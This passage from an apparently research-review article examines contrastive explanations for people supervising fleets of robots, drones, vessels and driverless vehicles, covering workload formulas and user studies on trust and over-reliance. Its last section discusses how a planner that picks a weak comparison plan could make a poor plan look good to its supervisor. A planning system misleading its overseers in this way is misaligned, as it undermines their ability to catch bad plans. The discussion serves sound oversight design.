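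With 30 units on a grid of 33 by 33 cells, the fastest version reduced the average number of pictures from about 24 to 6, in roughly the same computing time as the ordinary method. However, the routes became longer, and this version can fail to find a solution even when one exists. The supervisor in effect accepts these drawbacks in exchange for a plan that is easier to check. That may be worthwhile for aircraft on the ground or hazardous materials, but less so in a warehouse where speed is critical.

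Kottinger and colleagues justify the pictures with research showing that people detect crossing lines very quickly. Their experiments evaluated the planner but did not test whether supervisors caught more collisions. The pictures show only that the plan is safe, so they don't help someone who asks why a unit took a longer route.

*maPO* (Muppasani, Dey and colleagues, 2026) combines such pictures with answers to questions about individual units. The program converts a planner's log into linked records of each unit's first route, the collisions the planner detected, the unit it chose to reroute, and the revised route. If a supervisor asks why unit 3 waited, the program looks up the collision the wait prevented and describes it in a sentence. Because the program needs only a log in a standard format, it works with many kinds of planner.

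The program can compare a unit's final route with its first one, which the planner found while ignoring the other units. But the supervisor may have a different foil in mind. If the supervisor asks why unit 1 didn't wait instead of unit 3, the log can provide the planner's reason for choosing unit 3, if it was recorded. The log can't show what would have happened if unit 1 had waited unless the planner also tried that option.

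In one study, 28 computer science students and staff judged the generated explanations clearer than raw planner logs in 159 of 167 comparisons. Raw logs consist largely of coordinates, so almost any written explanation would be clearer. The study also didn't test whether people understood the plans correctly.

### Units that decide for themselves

All the methods above need a central planner, or at least a central log, and some teams have neither. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each unit can learn its own policy (a rule for choosing actions from what it observes) by trial and error, possibly without information about what the others are doing. There is then no joint plan to compare with a foil, and no central model in which to impose the foil.

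In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) answer questions by examining recorded or simulated runs. For each run, their program lists the tasks each unit completed, in order, and joins the lists wherever units worked on a task together. The resulting diagram shows which tasks definitely came before others.

Suppose unit 2 completes task A and then joins unit 4 for task C, while unit 1 completes task B elsewhere. Unit 2's record shows that A came before C. No chain of records links B to C, and the units share no clock, so the order of B and C is unknown. If the supervisor asks when units 2 and 4 do C, the program answers that A must be complete and B "may" need to be.

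For a "why not" question, the supervisor also states the circumstances, as in "Why don't units 2 and 4 do C when only A is complete?" The program compares these circumstances with the runs in which the two units did complete C. It searches for the shortest logical formula that separates the stated circumstances from those runs, and reports the missing conditions. In this example, the answer is that B may need to be complete.

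Boggess and colleagues applied the method to teams of up to nine units with up to 19 tasks. In two user studies, the diagrams and explanations made people significantly better at answering questions about the units' behaviour. Using the word "may" in the explanations is sensible because it keeps the program from presenting an unknown order as fact.

The word "must" is more doubtful because a condition that held in every successful run can look like a requirement, as in the Montezuma's Revenge example. The units may simply have learned to do A before C. To find out, someone would have to put them in a situation where A is incomplete and see what they do. A simulator makes this possible, although the units may behave oddly in situations they never met in training.

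Answers drawn from many runs can also miss what was unusual about one of them. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), an earlier method of this kind appears to explain particular behaviour but describes likely courses of events. A supervisor who asks why two units failed to rescue someone this morning needs to know what happened then, even if it was unusual.

The cause may be that a unit lacked information, a possibility the experts in Brandão and colleagues' study also raised. Unit 4 might have stayed away from task C because it never learned that unit 2 was waiting for help. Its decision could have been reasonable given what it had observed, and the fault would lie in the communication between the units. To discover this, the supervisor needs a record of what each unit did and what it could observe at the time.

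## What the interface must do when one person oversees many units

A person who supervises one robot can consider a question for as long as the robot can wait. If the person supervises twenty robots, reading about one leaves less time for the other nineteen. It helps to work out how much time the supervisor has before deciding what an interface should explain.

### The time budget

Fan-out is the number of units one person can supervise effectively. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula that earlier researchers had proposed for ground robots:

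FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a unit can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring it back to that level. If a unit can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the supervisor can attend to ten other units in the meantime, so the fan-out is 11.

Reading an explanation adds to the interaction time. Suppose each one takes 30 seconds to read. If the supervisor reads one at every interaction, the interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out drops to 7.7, or 7 whole units. If they read one at every fifth interaction, the average interaction takes 1.1 minutes and the fan-out is 10.

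The formula assumes that the supervisor never pauses, since 11 units with 1 minute each fill the whole 11-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy for more than 70% of the time. The last column of the table applies that limit to the example:

| Explanations read | Average interaction | Fan-out | Units at 70% busy |
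|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 minute | 11 | 7 |
| At every fifth interaction | 1.1 minutes | 10 | 7 |
| At every interaction | 1.5 minutes | 7 | 5 |

With a realistic workload, then, an occasional explanation may cost nothing in whole units, while constant explanation costs two units out of seven.

These figures assume that explanations leave neglect time unchanged, but some might lengthen it. If a robot keeps stopping because the planning model wrongly lists a door as locked, an explanation that mentions the door lets the supervisor correct the model, and the robot stops needing help there. With a 30-second explanation at every interaction, neglect time would have to rise from 10 minutes to 15 to restore a fan-out of 11. An explanation that the supervisor reads, agrees with and forgets does not lengthen neglect time, although it may still be useful for other reasons. An explanation could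 also make up for its 30 seconds by shortening the rest of the interaction, if the supervisor would otherwise have spent that time working out the reason alone.

### Time lost to waiting

Units rarely get attention at the moment they need it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add a waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A unit's wait time (WT) is the time it spends in a queue while the operator deals with another unit, plus the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In the example, an average wait of one minute cuts the fan-out from 11 to 6. Adding a 30-second explanation to every interaction cuts it to 5, not counting the extra queueing that the explanations would cause for other units.

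To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military and piloting experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. The researchers compared four versions of the display, with three people using each:

- a table of times and targets
- a timeline with the same information
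- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule
- a timeline with a program that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

An average of 264 seconds of waiting came from problems the operator hadn't noticed, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds while the operator worked on the aircraft. Adding the waits to the formula lowered the predicted capacity by 36% even for the version that fired by itself, and by as much as 67% for other displays. Three people per version are too few to trust the exact percentages, but unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting in both sessions.

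The version with recommendations did surprisingly badly in the busier session. Its users fixated on smoothing out predicted busy periods while missing aircraft that needed them and letting long queues build up. A tool for asking "why not B?" could distract a supervisor in the same way. Someone asking repeated questions about one drone may not notice that another has strayed into danger, so the interface should keep urgent alerts and the number of waiting units visible during questioning.

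The size of the fleet can also change during a shift. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in which one drone disappeared partway through. After each clip, participants named the colour of the missing drone and rated their workload.

Just after the swarm shrank by two drones, people tended to report at least as much workload as when it had been the smaller size all along. Just after it grew by two or four, they tended to report the same or less. These differences disappeared after larger changes, but accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight. The article reports no significance tests for these results, and real supervisors do much more than watch for missing drones. If the pattern holds for them, a supervisor who has just lost two units may not feel any freer to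 read explanations, and it is a bad time to offer one when many units have just been added.

### One person and a hundred robots

The largest swarms don't fit the formula, because the person no longer deals with each unit separately. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one commander directing such a swarm at US Army urban training sites as part of OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Oregon State University, where the researchers work, the commander chose a "play" for the robots and could make small adjustments to it, as a quarterback would.

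The team estimated the commander's workload from five components. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams explained that the estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another system from the same programme, which its developers field-tested to see whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

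These exercises show that one person can direct a hundred robots, but not that one person can understand or check what each robot does. A few minutes of overload may be harmless during an exercise but not when a robot is waiting for a veto. The exercises do suggest that supervisors could save time by dealing with units in groups. If each interaction in the earlier example served a group of five units, the same supervisor could manage 55 units instead of 11.

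When several units share a cause, explaining them together can save time. If a spill closes an aisle and makes twelve warehouse robots late, one 30-second explanation would replace twelve that would take six minutes in total.

The program needs to check that the cause is shared. It could remove the closure from the planning model, plan again, and see which delays disappear. If ten robots are now on time, they belong in the group, and the other two need their own explanations. This applies the abstraction method for single plans to a fleet, so it also depends on a planner that searches well. The swarm exercises tested group commands, so they offer only indirect support for group explanations.

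A supervisor needs access to individual robots as well as a summary of the fleet. Hunt and colleagues report from earlier research that heatmaps and other aggregate displays can reduce workload, but that operators don't always prefer them and often still need to look at single robots, for example to diagnose a fault. An interface could list "ten robots delayed by the closed aisle" and let the supervisor open any one of them to see its route, original arrival time and the reason for the delay. The supervisor should then be able to return to the same place in the fleet view.

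### What one change does to the others

Fan-out assumes that units are independent, but the units in a joint plan depend on each other. Even in the simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, where the aircraft were independent, delaying one of an aircraft's strikes usually changed when it reached all its later targets. The program that recommended schedule changes considered only one busy period at a time, so making those changes sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere.

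An interface should therefore show how a foil would affect other units before the supervisor commits to it. A timeline with one row per unit can show when two units need attention at the same time, because those periods line up vertically. Operators using the table of times had to cross-check entries to find these overlaps. But those using the plain timeline resolved problems no faster, although the study was too small to settle the question. The timeline may make comparisons easier without speeding up decisions.

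With many units, the interface also has to leave out some changes. It could show only those that make a unit miss a deadline, run short of battery or need attention while the supervisor is busy, instead of using a fixed percentage like the 10% threshold in CE-MRS.

### Explaining a manoeuvre before it happens

In most experiments on contrastive explanation, the interface gives an explanation only after the user asks a question. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) had a program choose the foils instead and show the explanation before the manoeuvre began. Their system supervises a single vessel that steers itself clear of others. It alerts a human supervisor and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor then approves it or takes over.

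The planner generates candidate routes by changing the vessel's speed and course by fixed amounts. It adds up seven penalties for each route, including those for collision risk, breaches of the international rules for preventing collisions, and departures from the planned speed and course. It proposes the route with the lowest total and repeats the calculation every five seconds.

The explanation program then works as follows:

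1. It simulates the vessel and its neighbours forward, five seconds at a time, and runs the planner at each step. It stops when the planner first departs from the original route, or when the predictions become too unreliable.
2. It takes two foils. One is the original route. The other is the cheapest candidate with a certain characteristic, such as a turn to port, a turn to starboard or a lower speed.
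3. For each foil, it finds the cost on which the proposed manoeuvre improves most.
4. It translates that cost into terms a mariner would use and inserts them into a sentence. For collision risk, this is the distance between the vessels at their closest point.

For each encounter in the study, the researchers picked by hand a characteristic for the second foil that a mariner would probably have in mind. A finished system would need a rule for choosing it.

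Citing only one cost keeps the explanation short but makes it one-sided. The program chooses only from the costs on which the proposal beats the foil, so the explanation never tells the supervisor what the foil would do better. For instance, a turn to port might keep the vessel closer to its course, but the explanation would mention only that the turn takes the vessel nearer to another ship. Adding the foil's greatest advantage would take one more line.

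Four experienced mariners, who had all held senior deck officer certificates, watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined each proposal. Two encounters involved one other vessel and two involved several. The mariners could pause and rewind the videos, though the researchers reminded them that time would be short in practice.

All four participants accepted the first two manoeuvres. Three declined the third, where two vessels approached head-on, because they wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the collision rules. One participant said that comparing the alternatives had made it easier to accept the third manoeuvre. One participant declined the fourth.

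Participants generally rated the explanations as useful for supervision and for understanding the system's reasoning. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information to make a decision. Jose and colleagues also infer from the ratings that explanations added to the workload, although the relevant question was about the ability to react quickly.

The article concludes that explanations help most in encounters with several vessels and can be a burden in simple ones. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on individual comments, because each rating covered all four encounters together. One mariner ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could help with several ships and even shorten reaction times. Nobody used a version without explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations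 improved any decision. Jose and colleagues also warn that some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty.

Applying these results to a fleet is extrapolation, since each participant watched one vessel and could stop the clock. Still, explanations prepared in advance seem well suited to a supervisor with many vessels, who can read one in a free moment instead of waiting for the planner. The interface could sort them by how soon each manoeuvre begins. It would also have to withdraw any explanation whose prediction proved wrong, for example because another ship had turned.

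Three of the four mariners wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One suggested that the system could offer a first alternative and let the supervisor replace it. This seems a good compromise for a fleet, because the supervisor has to formulate a question only when the system offers the wrong alternative. Another mariner pointed out that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so alternatives with a lower speed were unnecessary. Offering alternatives that nobody would consider wastes time that the system is meant to save.

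### Whether to wait for a question

Research on agent transparency provides more evidence about showing supervisors reasons before they ask. Transparency here means displaying what an automated adviser intends, why, and what it expects to happen. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, helped by a program that recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission.

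Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The program was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as what the commander intended. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, but workload and response times did not. Later findings are less consistent. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites some studies that found no benefit and others in which people made worse decisions because they agreed with the automation too readily.

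In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to let people decide when to see the reasons for a program's recommendations. In two experiments, 73 and 88 students chose which of two vehicles to send on each of 150 missions. They had to consider travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and the weight of each factor changed from mission to mission. The program recommended one vehicle and was right 80% of the time.

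The basic display showed how the program weighted the three criteria. The fuller display was close to a contrastive explanation, since it also showed which vehicle was better on each criterion and how the program had calculated the scores. When the program was wrong, it had overlooked or miscalculated something like the effect of rain, and anyone who checked the fuller display against the map could see the mistake.

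When they had the choice, students used the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They chose it more often for missions they considered difficult. Higher stakes made no significant difference. In the first experiment, students chose it for 40% of the missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus and 37% of the others. Many never used it, including 21 of the 88 students in the second experiment. Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than always seeing either display.

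Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a similar task. With the fuller display, people accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload. They did not reject wrong advice more often, and their general tendency to agree with the program increased.

The time budget's estimate of 30 seconds per explanation may therefore be too high. A comparison people can grasp at a glance might even shorten the interaction. But some of the speed could come from supervisors agreeing without checking, and approving good plans faster does little to protect against bad ones.

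The two lines of research support different approaches to when to explain. The mariners disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues take this, along with the comments about simple encounters, as a reason to provide explanations on request. That would keep most interactions short. But the students did not ask for more information when more was at stake, and a supervisor can't ask about a problem they haven't noticed. It would be reasonable to explain routine decisions only when the supervisor asks, and to show an explanation automatically when an error would be serious or hard to reverse. The pooled results give little reason to expect that this alone would catch more errors.

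Asking a question should also take as little effort as possible. Suggested questions, like the buttons in the conversational planning system, save typing, and the interface can base them on the unit the supervisor has just selected.

### Answers that arrive in time

An explanation is useless if it arrives after the decision. In the aircraft simulation, the operator had 30 seconds to stop a weapon from firing. In that time they had to notice the warning, remember what the aircraft was doing, and judge whether the target was right, so a 30-second explanation would have left no time to decide.

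Replanning with a foil can take minutes or produce no plan, so the interface should compare the expected time for an answer with the time left to decide. If the answer will be late, the interface should tell the supervisor immediately, so that they can object without the answer or ask for more time. It could also show a quick partial answer, such as the first rule that the foil breaks, and replace it if the planner finishes.

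The interface needs a default for when the supervisor's time to respond runs out. In the aircraft simulation, the weapon fired if the operator did nothing, so an operator who was still thinking had in effect agreed. That is the wrong default for an irreversible action. If the supervisor has asked a question, the interface could hold the action until they have read the answer.

Companies that run driverless vehicles already plan for requests for help that nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that a truck can request help from a remote specialist in situations such as an unusual road closure. If nobody responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Several other companies use a similar fallback, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey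 based on replies from seven companies. The report points out that this fallback assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without the help it requested.

Stopping can be unsafe. A ship on a collision course has to act, a circling drone uses up its battery, and a robot that waits in a narrow aisle may hold up ten others. A unit's default action while it waits for an answer has to depend on the unit and its situation, and the supervisor should be able to see that default in advance. The interface should also show which units an open question is delaying.

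### How many vehicles per person

Driverless taxis are probably the best-known case of a few people supporting many machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

Dividing the two figures gives about 43 vehicles per agent, but this is not a fan-out, because the 3,000 includes vehicles that are not on the road and the agents don't watch the vehicles continuously. They answer specific requests from a vehicle, which can use or reject the advice.

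This arrangement removes much of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell found most harmful, because the operator doesn't have to notice that a vehicle needs help. It works only for problems that the vehicle detects. A vehicle with high confidence in a wrong decision won't request help, and if nobody is monitoring it, the error may continue until someone else reports it.

Outsiders can't calculate how many more vehicles each agent could support. They would need the average time between requests and the average session length, and all seven companies declined to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

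The requests also reverse the usual direction of explanation, because the person answers the vehicle's questions, often about a single scene. A contrastive explanation would be most useful when the vehicle proposes an action that needs approval. At May Mobility, another of the seven companies, remote agents can approve a driving choice that takes the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. It would help the agent to know why the vehicle can't stay within its normal limits and what would happen if it waited.

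### Returning after an interruption

A supervisor of many units will often have to leave a question half-finished. Cummings and Mitchell use the term "cognitive reorientation" for the time a supervisor needs to recover an understanding of a unit. They couldn't measure it separately, because mouse movements show which aircraft an operator has selected but not when the operator has understood its situation again. In the earlier example, an extra 20 seconds of reorientation at every interaction would lower the fan-out from 11 to 8, almost as much as reading an explanation each time would.

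The interface can reduce this burden by saving the question, the foil, and any answer the supervisor has already seen. When the supervisor returns, it should show what has changed so that they don't have to reread everything. An on-screen explanation could also remind them what the unit was doing and why, though the experiments described here did not test this.

The saved answer may also be out of date. Suppose a supervisor asks why a delivery robot is crossing the yard rather than using a corridor, and learns that the corridor would take 3 minutes longer. They deal with another robot for 5 minutes and come back. By then the first robot is halfway across the yard and would have to turn round to use the corridor, which would now take 10 minutes longer. The interface should mark the old figure as expired or calculate a new one before the supervisor acts on it.

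### Turning a foil into an order

A supervisor who has seen the consequences of a foil may want the system to carry it out. In the maritime study, the mariners could only approve the proposed manoeuvre or take control of the vessel. Taking control may be acceptable with one vessel, but someone overseeing twenty would have to neglect the other nineteen. A button that adopts the foil would have let the mariners keep supervising, although it would not have helped those who wanted to talk to the other ships first.

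After the supervisor presses the button, and before any orders go out, the program should plan again from the current state, because the hypothetical plan started from an earlier state. It should then list every unit that will receive new instructions and flag any that can no longer meet a deadline. Each unit also needs a way to refuse an order that has become unsafe by the time it arrives.

Driverless vehicle companies rely heavily on this last check. All seven assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. But a US accident investigation found that a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. An interface can add some protection by stating which facts an order depends on and asking the supervisor to confirm those facts as well as the manoeuvre.

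Some foils should become standing rules. If a supervisor rejects the same aisle for one robot after another, the interface could offer to ban it for the whole fleet. This is one of the few ways a question about one unit could lengthen the neglect time of all the others. A mistaken ban would also affect the whole fleet, so the rule should expire unless somebody renews it.

### Keeping a record

Aurora records remote assistance sessions from the moment the specialist opens the tool, and links each recording to that specialist's user ID. If a crash happens during a session, the company's safety staff must analyse it. Markey's office asked whether the operator in the school bus incident had seen outdated images because of a slow connection, and only a record of what was on the screen at the time could settle that.

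Besides any video of the screen, the record of a contrastive explanation should contain the question in the supervisor's words, the foil as the program interpreted it, the state and planning model used for the answer, the answer, and any order that followed, each with its time. Investigators could then tell whether the model was wrong, the program had answered a different question, or the supervisor had acted on an expired answer.

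The same record would supply the data missing from the time budget: how long supervisors spend on explanations, how many other units wait in the meantime, and whether a unit runs longer without help after the supervisor has read an explanation and corrected something. Until an operator has measured these on its own fleet, the 30 seconds and the unchanged neglect time in the example remain assumptions.

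## Whether explanations improve a supervisor's decisions

An explanation is worth reading if it helps the supervisor approve good plans and stop bad ones. Few studies measure this directly. Many instead measure whether people liked the explanation or trusted the system, but a person can do both and still approve a bad plan.

### Five outcomes that can move separately

Researchers measure five main outcomes:

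- Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation or how helpful they find it.
- Understanding is what people can correctly work out afterwards, such as what the planner would do if an aisle closed.
- Trust is people's willingness to rely on the planner.
- Accuracy is how often people accept good plans and reject bad ones.
- Workload is the effort the task takes. A common measure is the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration.

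A supervisor may understand exactly why the planner avoids a corridor and still approve a bad plan if the planning model wrongly lists the corridor as blocked. Workload can fall because an explanation settles a question quickly, or because the supervisor has stopped checking the plans. More trust is an improvement only if the plans are good. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI assistants for everyday tasks, therefore counts trust as calibrated only when a person trusts a high-quality plan or distrusts a flawed one.

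Accuracy needs two figures, one for good plans and one for bad. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed 125 high school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each type of explanation went to 25 people:

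| Explanation shown | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

People who saw only reasons for the answer accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. They also rated their explanations helpful 83% of the time, more than any other group. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the differences in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance, though the 14-point rise in correct answers accepted is less likely to be.

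Half the answers in this experiment were wrong. If the same rates held for a planner that was right nine times out of ten, people would decide correctly 59% of the time without explanations, 66% with reasons for and against, and 71% with only reasons in favour. Researchers who reported only overall accuracy could then recommend giving only reasons in favour, even though those explanations let the most bad plans through.

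### Shorter answers from agents with beliefs and goals

A stated foil can shorten an explanation considerably. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that store beliefs, desires (the goals they pursue) and intentions (the courses of action they have committed to). Such an agent's options form a tree, in which goals branch into ways of achieving them and finally into actions.

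In one example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, from Ann's office or from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- Its goal is to get kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in her office.
- It ranks its own card above a colleague's.
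- It ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee.

When the user asks "why your own card rather than a colleague's?", the explanation keeps only two parts, that the program has its own card and that it ranks that card higher. The program finds the point in the tree where the two options separate and drops the goals and conditions that both share. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the user would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising. When the user states no foil, the program considers every alternative and keeps any part that matters for at least one of them.

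Winikoff measured the reduction in length on 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes. When the full explanation had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed about the same however long the full explanation was. Unlike model restriction, this method doesn't compute what would have happened under the foil. The answer can show that the agent ranks one option higher without giving any evidence that the option is better.

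To test whether people benefit from the shorter answers, Winikoff collected 161 responses online and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. About a third saw full explanations, a third contrastive ones and a third none.

When all participants compared the two kinds of explanation at the end, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. The groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

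Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. The median scores on a five-point scale were 3.5 and 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone. (Elsewhere the article swaps the 3.0 and the 3.17.) People given contrastive explanations also felt they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios, which could easily happen by chance.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence.

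Some contrastive answers probably addressed the wrong foil. In one scenario, a drone has agreed to guide a rescue worker but flies towards a charging station. The contrastive answer was that the drone was flying there instead of charging because it hadn't reached the station yet. Anyone wondering why it had left the rescue worker needed to know that its battery was low. Only the full answer included this, and people preferred that answer in this scenario. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

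The study measured trust and how well people thought they understood, but not whether they could spot a mistake. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so greater trust was appropriate. A badly designed agent with equally concise answers might have gained just as much trust.

### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation. Studies have often found that explanations cause over-reliance, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI.

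The largest test with contrastive explanations had 628 participants (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*). They had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and fitness levels. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks in which most groups had a simulated AI's suggestion, then five more alone. The AI was right 71% of the time.

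One group saw a one-sided explanation, which gave only the reasons for the suggestion. Other groups saw why the suggestion was better than an alternative, called the foil. For one of these groups, the foil was the choice that a model of human decisions predicted most people would make. For another, it was chosen at random, and for a third, it was the choice the participant had made before seeing the suggestion.

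| Explanation | Wrong suggestions followed | Correct choices alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| One-sided | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 54% | 41% |
| Contrastive, own choice as foil | 59% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from explanations with a predicted foil than from one-sided ones. This matters for supervisors, who may have to plan without the system. But no contrastive explanation significantly reduced over-reliance or made decisions more accurate while the AI was helping. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with AI help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who did the same tasks without it.

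The 58% figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because the wrong suggestions were the mistakes people were most likely to make anyway. The fall from 29% to 14% is better evidence of harm.

How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. People who scored higher on feeling connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, were more accurate overall but also followed more of its wrong suggestions.

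Over-reliance may be worse in long-term use than in a single session. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance grew as people used a system repeatedly, even in short sessions spread over time. People were also much more likely to over-rely on AI in difficult decisions, where a supervisor most needs a second opinion.

### Studies with plans and schedules

A supervisor can often check a plan step by step, unlike an exercise suggestion. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. People correctly judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans without an explanation and 1.76 with one, a significant improvement. Their trust in the planner did not change significantly.

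The explanations, however, told people whether the plan was correct, and why, before they decided, while the control group found out only afterwards. The experiment therefore tested whether people follow a reliable verdict, and they still went against it about 12% of the time. This is still useful evidence for showing supervisors the result of an independent check.

In another version, people chose a step and the language model rewrote the plan from there. Accuracy was slightly lower than without this option (1.38 out of 2) and trust was slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that people checked the revised plan less carefully because they assumed the revision had fixed its problems. A supervisor who has amended a plan several times might make the same assumption.

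*A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) tested model restriction. Its planner schedules home appliances and a battery to reduce energy costs, and users can ask what would happen if, for example, the washing machine had to run at another time. Among 128 people recruited online, those who could ask such questions were more satisfied with the recommended schedule than those who only saw it, and tended to report better understanding. These are self-ratings, so they don't show whether anyone made better decisions about the schedule.

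Explanations have also had little effect on professionals' decisions about schedules. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), nurses and shift planners used a prototype that suggested changes to a ward's shifts and gave a brief reason for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants liked the reasons, but the reasons did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted, and did not make them more confident in their decisions.

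Like the explanations in the maritime study, these reasons were one-sided, since the program cited only the problem that the suggested change reduced most. However, the prototype also highlighted violations of working-time rules in the shift plan, which gave planners something else to check.

*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) describes a more direct test that measured how quickly and accurately people repaired faulty schedules with and without an explanation tool.

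### When the system picks a weak foil

The strongest argument against contrastive explanations is that a planner that chooses the foil, the alternative its plan is compared with, can make any plan look good. Suppose the planner proposes a 40-minute plan when a 30-minute plan exists. If it compares its plan with one that takes 60 minutes, it can truthfully report a saving of 20 minutes. If the planner can always find a worse plan, it can report a saving whether its own plan is good or bad, so the saving is not evidence that the plan is good.

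A weak foil can make a wrong suggestion look better even if nobody intends it to. In the exercise experiment, whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the predicted foil was also wrong and usually less tempting than the suggestion. Seeing a second option didn't reduce over-reliance, and Buçinca and colleagues think this may be because people compared two poor choices and took the better one.

Letting the supervisor choose the foil might reduce over-reliance, because the planner's own plan can then lose the comparison. In the exercise experiment, people whose own choice was the foil followed just as many wrong suggestions, but the program always presented the AI's suggestion as better, even when the participant's choice was right, so the AI's suggestion could never lose the comparison. A planner that computes the foil plan can find that it is better and report this to the supervisor, as Krarup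 and colleagues recommend. None of the experiments covered here tested whether such reports reduce over-reliance.

A plan validator such as VAL can confirm that the hypothetical plan takes 60 minutes, but not that it is the fastest plan with the foil. Another might take only 35. To show that the foil is worse than the 40-minute plan, the planner needs a lower bound on the duration of any plan with the foil. If it can prove that every such plan takes at least 45 minutes, the foil adds at least 5 minutes, even if the planner's search missed the fastest one.

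Without such a proof, a longer search for the best plan with the foil still helps, as in Sarwar's web tool.

A log can provide the check for questions about what an agent has already done. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari use the example of a household robot that orders beer online rather than fetching one from the fridge. Their program finds a stored plan that includes the user's foil, identifies the conditions that only this plan needed and not the actual one, and searches the log for the last event that made each condition false. In the example, that event is the robot recording that the fridge had no beer.

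The user can look up that entry, but it shows only the robot's stored information, which could be wrong if a faulty sensor missed a bottle. The program may also choose a plan the user didn't mean, because when several stored plans include the foil, it picks the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the actual plan.

These designs meet the objection to different degrees:

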